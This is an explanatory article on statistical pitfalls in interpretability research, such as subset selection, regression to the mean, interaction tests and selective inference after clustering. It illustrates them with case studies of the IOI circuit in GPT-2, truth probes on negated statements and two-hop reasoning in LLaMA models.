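# Subset analysis of noisy interpretability results: when a finding is clean on only part of the data

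## What a noisy result is and what restricting to a subset does

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behavior in terms of its internal parts. In a typical study, they change one part, measure the effect on a few hundred prompts, and report the average. Often the average is weak because the change has a large effect on some prompts, almost none on others, and occasionally the opposite of the expected effect. Researchers may then notice that the result is clear on part of the data, such as one kind of sentence. Subset analysis means measuring the effect separately on such a part. It can uncover a mechanism that the model uses only on some inputs, but it can also produce a clear result where there is no real effect, because a dataset has many possible subsets and a few will look clear by chance.

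### The running example

Much of the work on this problem uses one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied this task in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Attention heads are components that move information from one position in the text to another. The team generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in names, places and objects at random.

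They scored the model by the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next word before converting scores to probabilities. The logit difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

The main tool for finding out which heads matter is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe as overwriting some of a model's internal activations with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, counts two prompts and three runs of the model. In the IOI case they could go like this:

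1. Run the sentence with three unrelated names in it, so that no name is the right answer, and save the output of one head.
2. Run the Mary-and-John sentence normally and note the logit difference.
3. Run the Mary-and-John sentence again with the saved output in place of the head's own.

If the logit difference drops from 3.5 to 2.9, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.6. That drop is the outcome, the quantity a study measures for each example.

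Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's output and found 26 heads, using a narrower form of patching that changes a head's influence only along chosen routes. Some of these heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from "John", and others, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers propose as the mechanism behind a behaviour.

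To test a circuit, researchers leave it running and replace everything outside it. How much of the full model's behaviour remains is the circuit's faithfulness. Wang and colleagues replaced each outside head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, having found that setting it to zero gave noisy results. The circuit's mean logit difference fell 0.46 short of the full model's, so it kept 87% of the performance. Later studies mostly use a ratio, which Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write as

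(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, G the full model, C the circuit with everything outside it replaced, and ∅ the baseline, in which the circuit is replaced as well. If the full model scores 3.5, the baseline 0.5 and the circuit 2.9, faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5), or 0.8. The ratio can be above 1 if the circuit outscores the full model, or below 0 if it scores lower than the baseline.

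Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the IOI circuit one prompt at a time. The circuit matched the model well on average but failed to match it on many individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and several scores were in the tens of thousands of percent.

### Four reasons why results scatter

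This scatter comes from differences in the names, the template, and the other prompt that supplied the replacement activations. The model adds no randomness, since the same patch on the same pair of prompts gives the same number every time. "Noise" here means variation that the researcher cannot yet explain. It has at least four possible sources, and splitting the data affects them differently.

**Too few examples.** Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact patching effects for the connections in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. The standard error of an average (its typical distance from the true value) is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts, so such an effect has an error of 10% of its size with 25 prompts and 25% with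 4. The usual shortcut, which estimates patching effects from gradients without running every patch, was noisier, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean. More data fixes this problem, but splitting a small dataset into thirds makes it worse, because each third has an error about 1.7 times that of the whole. The thirds give different results, and those differences change with a new draw of prompts.

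Faithfulness is a fraction, so it is unstable when the denominator is small. Suppose two prompts both have a baseline of zero. On the first, the full model scores 4.0 and the circuit scores 3.6, so faithfulness is 90%. On the second, the model hardly prefers either name and scores 0.1, while the circuit scores 0.3. Faithfulness there is 300%, even though the circuit is closer to the model than on the first prompt (off by 0.2 instead of 0.4). The mean of the two percentages is 195%, but summing the scores before dividing gives 3.9 / 4.1, or 95%.

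Both orders of averaging are in use. Wang and colleagues averaged first, while *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic in language models, takes the mean of the per-prompt percentages. On the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores from per-prompt averaging. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) explains the extreme scores using a different task, matching a verb to a singular or plural noun. It measures how far the ratio is from 1, and for one prompt that distance reached 20, though most prompts from the same template scored well. The huge values usually occurred when the full model's response was near zero, and the undivided difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. So if the metric causes the extreme scores, splitting the prompts by the size of the denominator puts those scores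 mostly in one group, and switching to the undivided difference removes them.

**Heterogeneity** means real differences between examples in the effect or in the mechanism behind it. The IOI templates, for instance, come in two name orders. The right answer is the first name in the sentence in ABBA prompts, as in the Mary-and-John example, and the second name in BABA prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt and found that the circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two clean clusters, one for each order. A name mover in layer 9 takes part in both, but the signals that reach it differ markedly between them. When examples differ in this way, splitting them by the relevant property gives two groups that differ on new prompts too. Splitting them by an irrelevant property, such as the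 length of the place name, gives two groups that look like the whole. A failed search for a subset is therefore weak evidence that none exists, because the researcher may never have tried the relevant property.

If there is no effect, the outcomes scatter around zero, and any rule for splitting the data that the researcher fixed beforehand gives an average of roughly zero in both subsets. A researcher who tries enough rules will still find one that seems to work, but it will stop working on new prompts. More data helps here as well, but the average settles at zero.

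On a single small dataset, all four sources can produce a strong result on one part of the data and a weak one on the rest. If the contrast came from having too few examples, or from trying many rules where there was no effect, it should fade when the researcher draws fresh prompts, while a real difference between the groups should reappear. A contrast that comes from the metric may also reappear if the rule happens to sort prompts by the size of the denominator, and then only switching to the plain gap will distinguish it from a real difference. More than one source can also be present at once. Miller and colleagues found systematically higher faithfulness on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts, in the same data that contained the outliers of tens of thousands of percent.

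### What an average leaves out

Suppose patching a head lowers the logit difference by 0.2 on average. The drop could be 0.2 on every prompt, or 0.6 on a third of the prompts and zero on the rest. In the second case, "this head contributes 0.2" is false for every prompt.

If there were no other variation, a plot of the individual outcomes would show which case holds. The uniform effect would give a single spike at 0.2, and the mixed effect would give a tall spike at 0 and a shorter one at 0.6. Real outcomes vary around these values. If that variation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mixed case still has two humps. At 0.3, the humps merge into one with a heavier right side, which is easy to mistake for plain noise. The following table shows the expected results for a standard deviation of 0.3 and 90 prompts, 30 of which belong to the affected third. The figure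 after each ± is the standard error.

| | 0.2 on every prompt | 0.6 on a third, 0 on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all 90 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 0.20 ± 0.04 |
| Mean over the 30 | 0.20 ± 0.05 | 0.60 ± 0.05 |
| Mean over the other 60 | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.00 ± 0.04 |
| Outcomes below zero | 25% | 34% |
| Outcomes above 0.5 | 16% | 24% |

With a uniform effect, discarding two thirds of the data makes the result less certain, and the mean drops from about six standard errors above zero to under four. With the mixed effect, the mean rises from under five standard errors above zero to about eleven. A result that gets clearer on fewer prompts is therefore expected when an effect varies across prompts, but a lucky choice of prompts can produce the same pattern.

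The other 60 prompts are the complement of the subset, and the subset's share of the whole, here a third, is its coverage. The overall mean equals the coverage times the subset's mean plus the remaining share times the complement's mean, so if the subset's mean is above the overall mean, the complement's must be below it. If a head has an average effect of zero on all the prompts and 0.3 on a third of them, its effect on the rest must average −0.15. The head therefore can't be helping on some prompts and doing nothing on the others. It would have to do harm on the others, which is a much odder claim, and researchers who report only the subset never have to defend it.

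The rule used to select a subset is rarely perfect. If a rule selects a third of the prompts but only half of those prompts belong to the affected group, the subset's mean is 0.3 and the complement's is 0.15. A modest difference like this may come from a real, sharp division that the rule only approximates.

### Four kinds of subset rule

A subset rule is the condition that determines which examples belong to the subset. The information a rule uses matters more than how sensible the rule sounds.

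The safest subsets are defined by a property of the input, such as name order. Anyone can sort prompts into ABBA and BABA without running the model, so the sorting cannot depend on how the measurement came out.

A rule for choosing the subset can also use the model's answer. Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the model completed correctly. This filter is common and reasonable, because it is hard to find a circuit for getting the answer right on prompts where the model gets it wrong. It should remove few prompts for GPT-2 small on IOI, but it might remove half on a harder task. However, the answer is not independent of the outcome, because the logit difference that makes an answer right or wrong is also the number from which a patching effect is subtracted, and it appears in the denominator of the faithfulness ratio.

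Other rules rely on an internal measurement, such as how strongly a head attends to a name. Rai and colleagues gave each prompt a profile of attribution scores, which estimate how much each connection in the model contributes to the output, and used a clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar profiles. They treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, not as findings. This caution is justified because an attribution score approximates a patching effect, so a rule built on it comes close to sorting prompts by the result. Internal measurements also offer far more rules to choose from. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and a rule could set a threshold on any of them at any position in the sentence.

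Finally, a rule can use the outcome itself, by keeping only the prompts where the patch had a large effect. The measured effect on those prompts is then guaranteed to be large, even if the head does nothing.

The danger grows along this list because each outcome mixes a real effect with accidents of the particular prompt, and a rule can pick up those accidents only if it has some connection with them. A single input property fixed in advance has no such connection. The model's answer comes from the same run as the outcome, an internal measurement may share most of the outcome's computation, and a cut on the outcome itself selects on the effect and the accidents together. This ranking assumes that only one rule of each kind is tried. Someone who tries two hundred input properties and reports the best can end up worse off than someone who chose one attribution threshold beforehand and kept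 to it.

### From a plot to a rule

In practice, most subset analyses begin with a disappointing average rather than a rule for choosing the subset. The sensible next step is to plot the outcome for every example. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) plotted histograms of how far the circuit's predictions diverged from the model's on IOI and two other tasks. On IOI, the worst cases were more than five standard deviations from the mean. Plotting the outcome against a second quantity can be even more useful. Wu and colleagues plotted each prompt's error against the size of the full model's response, which showed the unstable denominator directly.

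The next step is to read the extreme cases. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* took the ten worst pairs of prompts for each circuit and compared the circuit's most likely next words with the full model's. This selects pairs by their outcome, which is harmless as long as they are used to show how badly the circuit can fail or to suggest an idea. It helps to read some randomly chosen prompts as well. If all ten of the worst pairs have the BABA order, that means little until one knows how common BABA prompts are in the middle of the plot.

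From this reading the researcher guesses a rule, preferably one that uses only the input, such as "the effect is there when the right name comes second". Because the researcher forms this guess after seeing the outcomes, the prompts that suggested it will naturally agree with it. *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, a guide by an experienced supervisor of interpretability papers, recommends keeping track of which results came before a claim and which came after. For exploratory work, it also recommends scepticism towards any p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect) of 0.001 or above, because there are so many possible hypotheses.

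So the rule should be tested on data that had no part in suggesting it. The researcher pre-specifies the rule by writing it down, then applies it to held-out prompts and measures the effect in both the subset and the complement. For IOI this takes little effort, since the templates and a list of names can generate as many new prompts as needed. But new names in the same 15 templates test the rule only on those templates, and a rule that passes may still fail on a sentence built differently.

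## How choosing a subset can make chance look like an effect

Suppose a researcher patches a head that does nothing for the task. The outcomes on 300 prompts are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and they vary only because of accidents such as which replacement sentence each prompt drew. The mean over all 300 will usually be within 0.11 of the true effect, which is zero. But if the researcher keeps only some of the prompts, the same outcomes can look like a strong effect.

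### Sorting noise

The crudest method is to keep the 100 prompts with the largest outcomes. In a normal distribution, the top third begins 0.43 standard deviations above the mean. The average value above a cutoff is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff divided by the share of the data above it, or 0.364 / 0.333 = 1.09. Because the cut removes all the low values, the standard deviation among the remaining prompts is only 0.53. Researchers usually call a result significant when the t statistic, a mean divided by its standard error, is above about 2. Here it is 1.09 / (0.53 / √100), or just over 20.

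Few people would do this knowingly, but a milder version is easy to miss. Suppose the researcher sorts the prompts by a property that correlates 0.3 with the noise, such as the model's confidence in the same patched run. This correlation is weak, and the property accounts for only 9% of the variance in the outcomes. The top third by this property still has a mean outcome of 0.3 × 1.09, or 0.33. The standard deviation falls only slightly, to 0.97, so t is about 3.4 and the p-value is about 0.001. A histogram of these 100 outcomes would not look suspicious.

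More data makes this worse. With 3,000 prompts, the top third by the same property still has a mean of 0.33, but the standard error is smaller, so t rises to 10.7.

### Searching through groups

A researcher who tries enough properties can also get a clean subset from ones that have no connection with the noise. When there is no effect, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in 20. Across 20 independent subsets, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *Subgroup analysis in clinical trials* cites a check of the false-positive rate in medicine. Researchers often compare a trial's randomly assigned groups on many characteristics before treatment starts, when any difference must be due to chance, and they find significant differences about as often as the arithmetic predicts. Subsets that overlap tend to give false positives together, so the chance of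 at least one is somewhat lower than for independent subsets.

The size of the best result is also predictable. If the 300 prompts fall into ten separate groups of 30, each group's mean has a standard error of 0.18. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the center, so the best group has an expected mean of 0.28. That is usually not significant, but a researcher can get a significant result by combining groups. Suppose the researcher divides the prompts by the 15 IOI templates, with 20 prompts each, and keeps the five templates with the highest means. Even if the head does nothing, these 100 prompts will on average have a mean of 0.23 and a t of 2.3, which is enough to report that "the head matters in a third of the templates".

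The table gives the expected results for each way of keeping a third of the prompts when there is no effect.

| How the researcher picks the third | Mean, 300 prompts | t, 300 prompts | Mean, 3,000 prompts | t, 3,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By one unrelated property, fixed beforehand | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The best five of 15 templates | 0.23 | 2.3 | 0.07 | 2.3 |
| By a property that correlates 0.3 with the noise | 0.33 | 3.4 | 0.33 | 10.7 |
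| By the outcome itself | 1.09 | 20.6 | 1.09 | 65 |

When a search through templates produces an effect by chance, more data shrinks the effect but leaves the t statistic the same, so a reader who looks only at p-values won't notice the improvement. If the property used to choose the subset shares noise with the outcome, more data doesn't shrink the effect.

### One test can stand for many

A standard correction for searching is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold becomes 0.0025 and the chance of any false positive falls back to about 5%. The tests are hard to count, however, because they include those a researcher would have run if the data had been different.

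Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish fishing, where a researcher runs many tests and reports the best, from a problem they think is far more common, where the researcher runs a single sensible test but would have run a different one if the data had come out differently. Their invented example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths problem about health care or one about the military. The researcher could explain a pattern that appears only in men by saying that men are more ideological, or one that appears only in women by saying that women are more sensitive to context. In either case, the researcher runs only one test and reports it honestly.

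Gelman and Loken take their real examples from psychology. Two papers published in the same journal in the same year linked women's behavior to the menstrual cycle. One compared days 6–14 with the rest of the cycle and reported an effect on clothing color across all the women. The other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and reported opposite effects on voting in single and married women. Each team found a statistically significant result in the comparison it focused on. Gelman and Loken accept that neither team was fishing for significance. They object that nothing fixed the choice of days and groups in advance, and that each choice would have seemed like the only natural one to someone looking at that dataset.

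Suppose a researcher colors a plot of outcomes on IOI prompts by four properties, each of which splits the prompts in half: name order, whether the correct name is short, whether the sentence mentions a shop, and whether the object is edible. The researcher then tests only the half that stands out most. If the attention head has no effect and the four splits are unrelated to each other, the most striking of the eight halves will have a p-value below 0.05 about 25% of the time. The researcher will also be able to explain the result, whichever half it appears in. For example, they could attribute an effect in BABA prompts to the correct name being closer to the end of the sentence, or an effect in ABBA prompts to the correct name opening the sentence.

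Gelman and Loken point out that a p-value describes how often a result this strong would appear if there were no real effect, and that this frequency depends on what the researcher would have done with other datasets. They have some sympathy with the reply that a paper should report what the data showed, and that different data would naturally have led to a different paper, but they note that accepting it means giving up the p-value. They also say that the problem would be minor with large real differences, large samples and precise measurements. Interpretability researchers can often get large samples, but as the table shows, these help only against some kinds of selection.

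### What happens on a retest

If the researcher patches the 100 prompts with the largest outcomes again, using new replacement sentences, their mean outcome drops from 1.09 to about zero, even though the model has not changed. These prompts were in the top third because their first replacement sentences happened to push the outcome up, and the new ones do not push it up on average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

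The drop is smaller when some of the variation is real. If a share *s* of the variance between prompts comes from lasting differences in the effect, and both those differences and the noise are normally distributed, a group that scored 1.09 above the overall mean will score about *s* × 1.09 above it on the retest. If a quarter of the variance is real, the group will score about 0.27 above the mean. A researcher who selected a subset by its outcome should therefore expect the effect to shrink even if the subset is genuine, so a smaller effect on the retest is not evidence against it. The subset holds up if it still differs clearly from the other prompts on the retest.

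A retest can also fail to expose the problem. The subset that the researcher chose by the model's confidence in the patched run had a mean of 0.33. If the researcher patches the same 100 prompts with new replacement sentences, the mean falls to zero, as it should. But if the researcher generates 300 new prompts, patches them, and selects the third with the highest confidence in their own patched runs, the mean is 0.33 again, because the same chance variation affects both confidence and outcome within each run. The result then holds up on new prompts even though it is an artifact. To avoid this, the researcher has to measure confidence in a separate run, with a different replacement sentence from the one used to measure the outcome.

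### Significant in the subset but not in the rest

An effect can be significant in a subset and not significant in the complement even if it is the same size in both. Researchers often treat this pair of results as evidence that the effect is specific to the subset, which is a mistake even when they fixed the subset in advance. *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, gives a counterexample. One estimate is 25 with a standard error of 10, which is significant (p = 0.012). The other is 10 with a standard error of 10, which is far from significant. The difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14. This difference is only 1.1 standard errors from zero, so the data are compatible with the same effect in both groups.

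A later post, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), shows that even results of p = 0.2 and p = 0.005 from two identical experiments differ by just 1.1 standard errors. Most researchers would ignore the first result and call the second strong evidence.

A uniform effect will often be detected in one subset and missed in another. Suppose a patch has the same effect on ABBA and BABA prompts, and a study has enough prompts of each type to detect the effect half of the time. Then half of such studies will find the effect in one name order and not in the other. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, lists inferring a real difference from this pattern among the likely reasons why so many small psychology studies report that an effect depends on some condition. The blog lists this inference below the practice of splitting the data by some convenient variable after the main result has disappointed.

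The right tool is an interaction test, which asks whether the effect differs between the subset and its complement. In its simplest form, it divides the difference between the two means by the standard error of that difference:

(mean of subset − mean of complement) / √(SE of subset² + SE of complement²)

Medical statisticians have recommended formal interaction tests for decades, with limited success. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power* (Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues, 2013) cites four reviews of clinical trials from 1985 onwards, in which the share of trials that reported such a test ranged from 6% to 43%.

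An interaction test gives no protection against a subset that the researcher chose by looking at the results. It even makes chance look slightly more like an effect, because putting the prompts with lucky noise in the subset leaves the unlucky ones in the complement, which moves the two means in opposite directions. For the best five of 15 templates, t is 2.3 for the subset alone and 2.8 for the comparison with the other ten. For the property that correlates 0.3 with the noise, t rises from 3.4 to 4.1. A researcher can therefore follow good practice by reporting the complement and running the interaction test, and still be describing only noise.

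### How much data a difference needs

Interaction tests need more data than tests of an overall mean. Suppose the outcomes of N prompts have standard deviation σ, and a property splits the prompts into equal halves.

- The overall mean has a standard error of σ/√N.
- Each half has N/2 prompts, so the variance of its mean is 2σ²/N.
- The variances add when one mean is subtracted from the other, which gives 4σ²/N. The difference therefore has a standard error of 2σ/√N, twice that of the overall mean.

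Halving a standard error takes four times as much data, so detecting a difference between the halves as large as the overall mean takes four times the data needed to detect the mean. The difference may well be smaller than the mean, which would require even more data. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), also from Gelman's blog, derives the same doubling of the standard error for trials with a treated and an untreated group, and reaches 16 by assuming that the difference is half the size of the main effect. The last column below assumes a study just large enough to detect an overall mean of 0.2 in 80% of attempts.

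| Effect in each half | Difference | Data needed, compared with the mean | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.15 | 0.1 | 16 times | 10% |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 times | 29% |
| 0.4 and 0 | 0.4 | the same | 80% |

The rare successes in the top row are also misleading. The true difference is 0.7 standard errors, but an estimate has to be about 2 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and in the post's simulation the estimates above that threshold average 2.4. Anyone who repeats such a study should expect to find less than a third of the published difference. This is regression to the mean again, but with selection among studies instead of prompts.

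Detecting the same difference between a subset and the rest of the data takes more examples when the split is unequal. By the variance formula in Reichmann and colleagues, the total number needed is proportional to 1 / (p(1 − p)), where p is the subset's share of the examples. With a subset that makes up a third of the data, the total is 12.5% larger than for an even split, and with one that makes up a tenth, it is 2.8 times as large. An interaction test that finds no significant difference on a small subset is therefore weak evidence that the effect is uniform. *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (Brookes, Whitley and colleagues, 2001) gives the same warning about any apparent lack of difference in a study not designed to detect one.

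The bottom row of the table matters most for interpretability, because researchers who find a clean subset often claim that the mechanism is active there and absent elsewhere. If that is true, the difference between the subset and its complement is large, and the test for it is easy to pass. In the earlier example, the patch had an effect of 0.6 on 30 prompts and zero on the other 60. The difference is about nine standard errors from zero, while the overall mean is under five standard errors from zero. So if a researcher claims that an effect exists only in the subset but can't show a significant difference from the complement, either there is too little data or the claim is wrong.

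### Testing clusters on the data that formed them

Researchers sometimes use an algorithm to pick the subsets, for example by clustering prompts by their attribution scores, and then test whether the clusters differ. If the test uses the same measurements as the clustering, it will almost always show a difference, because the algorithm grouped the prompts by how similar those measurements were.

Suppose we draw 300 values of a single variable from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then cluster them into two groups. The split falls near zero, so the group means are about 0.8 and −0.8, and an ordinary t-test on the difference gives a t of about 23. The test assumes that the groups were defined before the data were collected, in which case a gap of 1.6 would be extremely unlikely. But splitting the values near zero makes a gap of about that size inevitable, even though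 they all came from the same distribution.

In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) generated 100 two-dimensional points of pure noise and grouped them into three clusters. They used hierarchical clustering, which starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. They then tested two of the three clusters for a difference in means. Over 2,000 simulated datasets, the standard test produced far too many small p-values. The same problem arises in biology, where researchers routinely cluster cells by gene activity to find cell types and then test the types for differences in the same data. A popular software package has a function that does this.

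Gao and colleagues show that clustering one half of the data and testing on the other half also fails. To run the test, the researcher must assign each point in the second half to a cluster, and does so using that point's own measurements. In the one-dimensional example, clustering the first half gives the rule "above or below zero", and applying that rule to new noise again separates high values from low ones. Fresh data only help if the researcher assigns the new examples using something other than the measurement under test. For example, a researcher could cluster prompts by wording and test a patching effect. Clustering by attribution scores instead would not be safe, because they are too closely related to the patching effect.

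Gao and colleagues' solution belongs to a family of methods called selective inference, which correct a test for the fact that the data suggested the hypothesis. The ordinary p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the true means are equal. They replace it with

P(gap at least as large as the observed one | the algorithm finds these two clusters)

where the bar means "given that". The comparison is now with only those datasets that would have produced the same clusters, all of which have a sizable gap anyway.

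To calculate this, they hold everything else about the data fixed and move the two clusters closer together or farther apart along the line between their centers. At each distance, they check whether the algorithm would still find the same two clusters. For common forms of hierarchical clustering, they can work this out exactly without rerunning the algorithm. In one of their illustrations, the clusters are 4 units apart and the algorithm recovers them at any distance of 2.8 or more. The test therefore compares the gap of 4 only with gaps of at least 2.8, instead of with all gaps from zero upwards. If chance alone gave a gap above 4 in one dataset out of 3,000 and a gap above 2.8 in one out of 50, the ordinary p-value would be 1/3,000, or 0.0003. The corrected one would be 50/3,000, or 0.017, which is fifty times larger but still below 0.05. On pure noise, the corrected test gives false positives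 at the intended rate.

*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) extends the method to k-means, a widely used algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centers. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends it to tests of one measurement at a time. A researcher could use such a test to check whether two groups of prompts differ in their use of one head.

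The correction makes the test less likely to detect real differences because it holds so much of the data fixed. It also assumes that the noise is normally distributed and that its variance is known or, failing that, overestimated. Per-prompt faithfulness scores have extreme outliers and are far from normally distributed. The correction accounts only for the clustering step, so if a researcher tries several algorithms or numbers of clusters and keeps the most attractive result, the p-value doesn't account for that choice. A small corrected p-value also shows only that the average true values in the two clusters differ. For example, if an effect rises smoothly with sentence length, an algorithm will split the prompts into a high group and a low group, and the test will correctly find a difference between them, even though the model may handle all the prompts in the same way.

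## Case studies in which one kind of input explained the noise

Some noisy results come from mixing different kinds of input, although searching through subsets can also make chance look like an effect. In each of these five cases, researchers studying language models traced a weak or erratic result to a property of the examples. The property explains nearly all of the scatter in some cases and only part of it in others.

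### Truth probes and negated statements

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to detect some property of the input. For a truth probe, they run the model on true and false statements, save the activations near the end of each statement, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also works on topics it wasn't trained on, the activations may contain a general representation of truth.

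Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an earlier truth probe on Meta's LLaMA 30b. They trained it on statements about animals, cities and other topics, then tested it on scientific facts, which were not in the training data. The probe was right more than 80% of the time. When they negated the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell below 50%. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only slightly above chance.

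| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

On an equal mix of affirmative and negated statements, the probe at layer 56 would have scored about 60% and looked like a weak detector of truth. About half of the negated statements were true, so a probe that detected nothing would have scored about 50% on them. This probe's separate score on them was 37%, which means that its output still depended on truth but tended to be the opposite of the correct answer. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probe had probably found another feature that goes along with truth only in affirmative statements.

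Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed a formula that explains the reversal. They approximate the activation for a statement as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which separates true from false in the same way for both kinds of statement. The vector t_P is a second direction whose sign flips when the statement is negated.

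Going from false to true shifts the activation by 2(t_G + t_P) in affirmative statements and by 2(t_G − t_P) in negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements looks roughly along t_G + t_P. On negated statements, the change in its score from false to true is therefore proportional to

(t_G − t_P) · (t_G + t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe also works on negated statements. If the two vectors are equally long, it does no better than chance on them, and if t_P is longer, it classifies true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

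Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions in an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model. They used six topics, each with an affirmative and a negated version, and tested the directions on whichever topic they had left out. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. It is 1 for a perfect detector, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 for a perfectly reversed detector. The AUROC along t_G was close to 1 for both kinds of statement. The AUROC along t_P was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

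The presence of "not" is a property of the input, and even before anyone had seen a result, there was a reason to test it. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that if a model has beliefs, its attitudes to a claim and its negation should be consistent. Bürger and colleagues took the split between statements with and without "not" from this published failure and tested it on different models, although four of their six topics came from the collection Levinstein and Herrmann had used.

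The formula made little difference to accuracy on topics left out of training. The classifier that Bürger and colleagues built on it was right 93.9% of the time, and ordinary logistic regression trained on the same mix of statements was right 94.6% of the time. The gain came from including negated statements in the training data. On lies that the model told in role-play scenarios, their classifier was right 94% of the time and logistic regression 79%. However, Bürger sorted 208 replies by hand, and this comparison uses only the 104 that he judged to be unambiguous. On the 18 ambiguous lies, their classifier was right 59% of the time and logistic regression 68%.

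Later studies have found that the reversal depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same topic. In Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on all six topics. In Llama-3.1-8B they worked on four, and in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B they worked on all six. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so some successes may be weak.

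The reversal also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated versions, but probes from the middle layers worked well on both. The two directions change as the formula requires. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a closely related model, each explained about 33%, and after that t_G explained more than t_P. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing.

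Choosing the best layer is also a form of selection, though a mild one here. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.938 at the best layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When a permutation test repeated the analysis with shuffled truth labels, the average AUROC was 0.588 rather than the 0.5 expected by chance, because the procedure still selected the highest-scoring layer.

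The split also holds in newer models. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted the same formula to Qwen3-32B, and the general direction separated true from false perfectly within both kinds of statement. But a model does not necessarily use a direction that separates them. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with the models' own answers in six base models and in the assistants their developers had trained from them. Probes detected the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers did not reflect it. The further training fixed the answers.

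### Two-hop questions and the fact in the middle

To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model could first identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall who his mother is. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, which connects the two facts. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for these two steps inside three sizes of LLaMA 2. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer", and gave each prompt two tests:

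1. They compared the prompt with one about a song by somebody else. If the model takes the first step, its activations should point more strongly to "Stevie Wonder" when the song is "Superstition".
2. They changed the activations slightly so that they pointed more strongly to "Stevie Wonder". If the model takes the second step, its completion should become more like its completion of "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

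A prompt would pass both tests 25% of the time by chance. At the best layer of the smallest model, 46% of prompts passed both. When the team altered the relation instead of the song (for example, "a plagiarist of" in place of "the singer of"), the figure was 38%. These averages suggest that the model takes both steps somewhat more often than chance.

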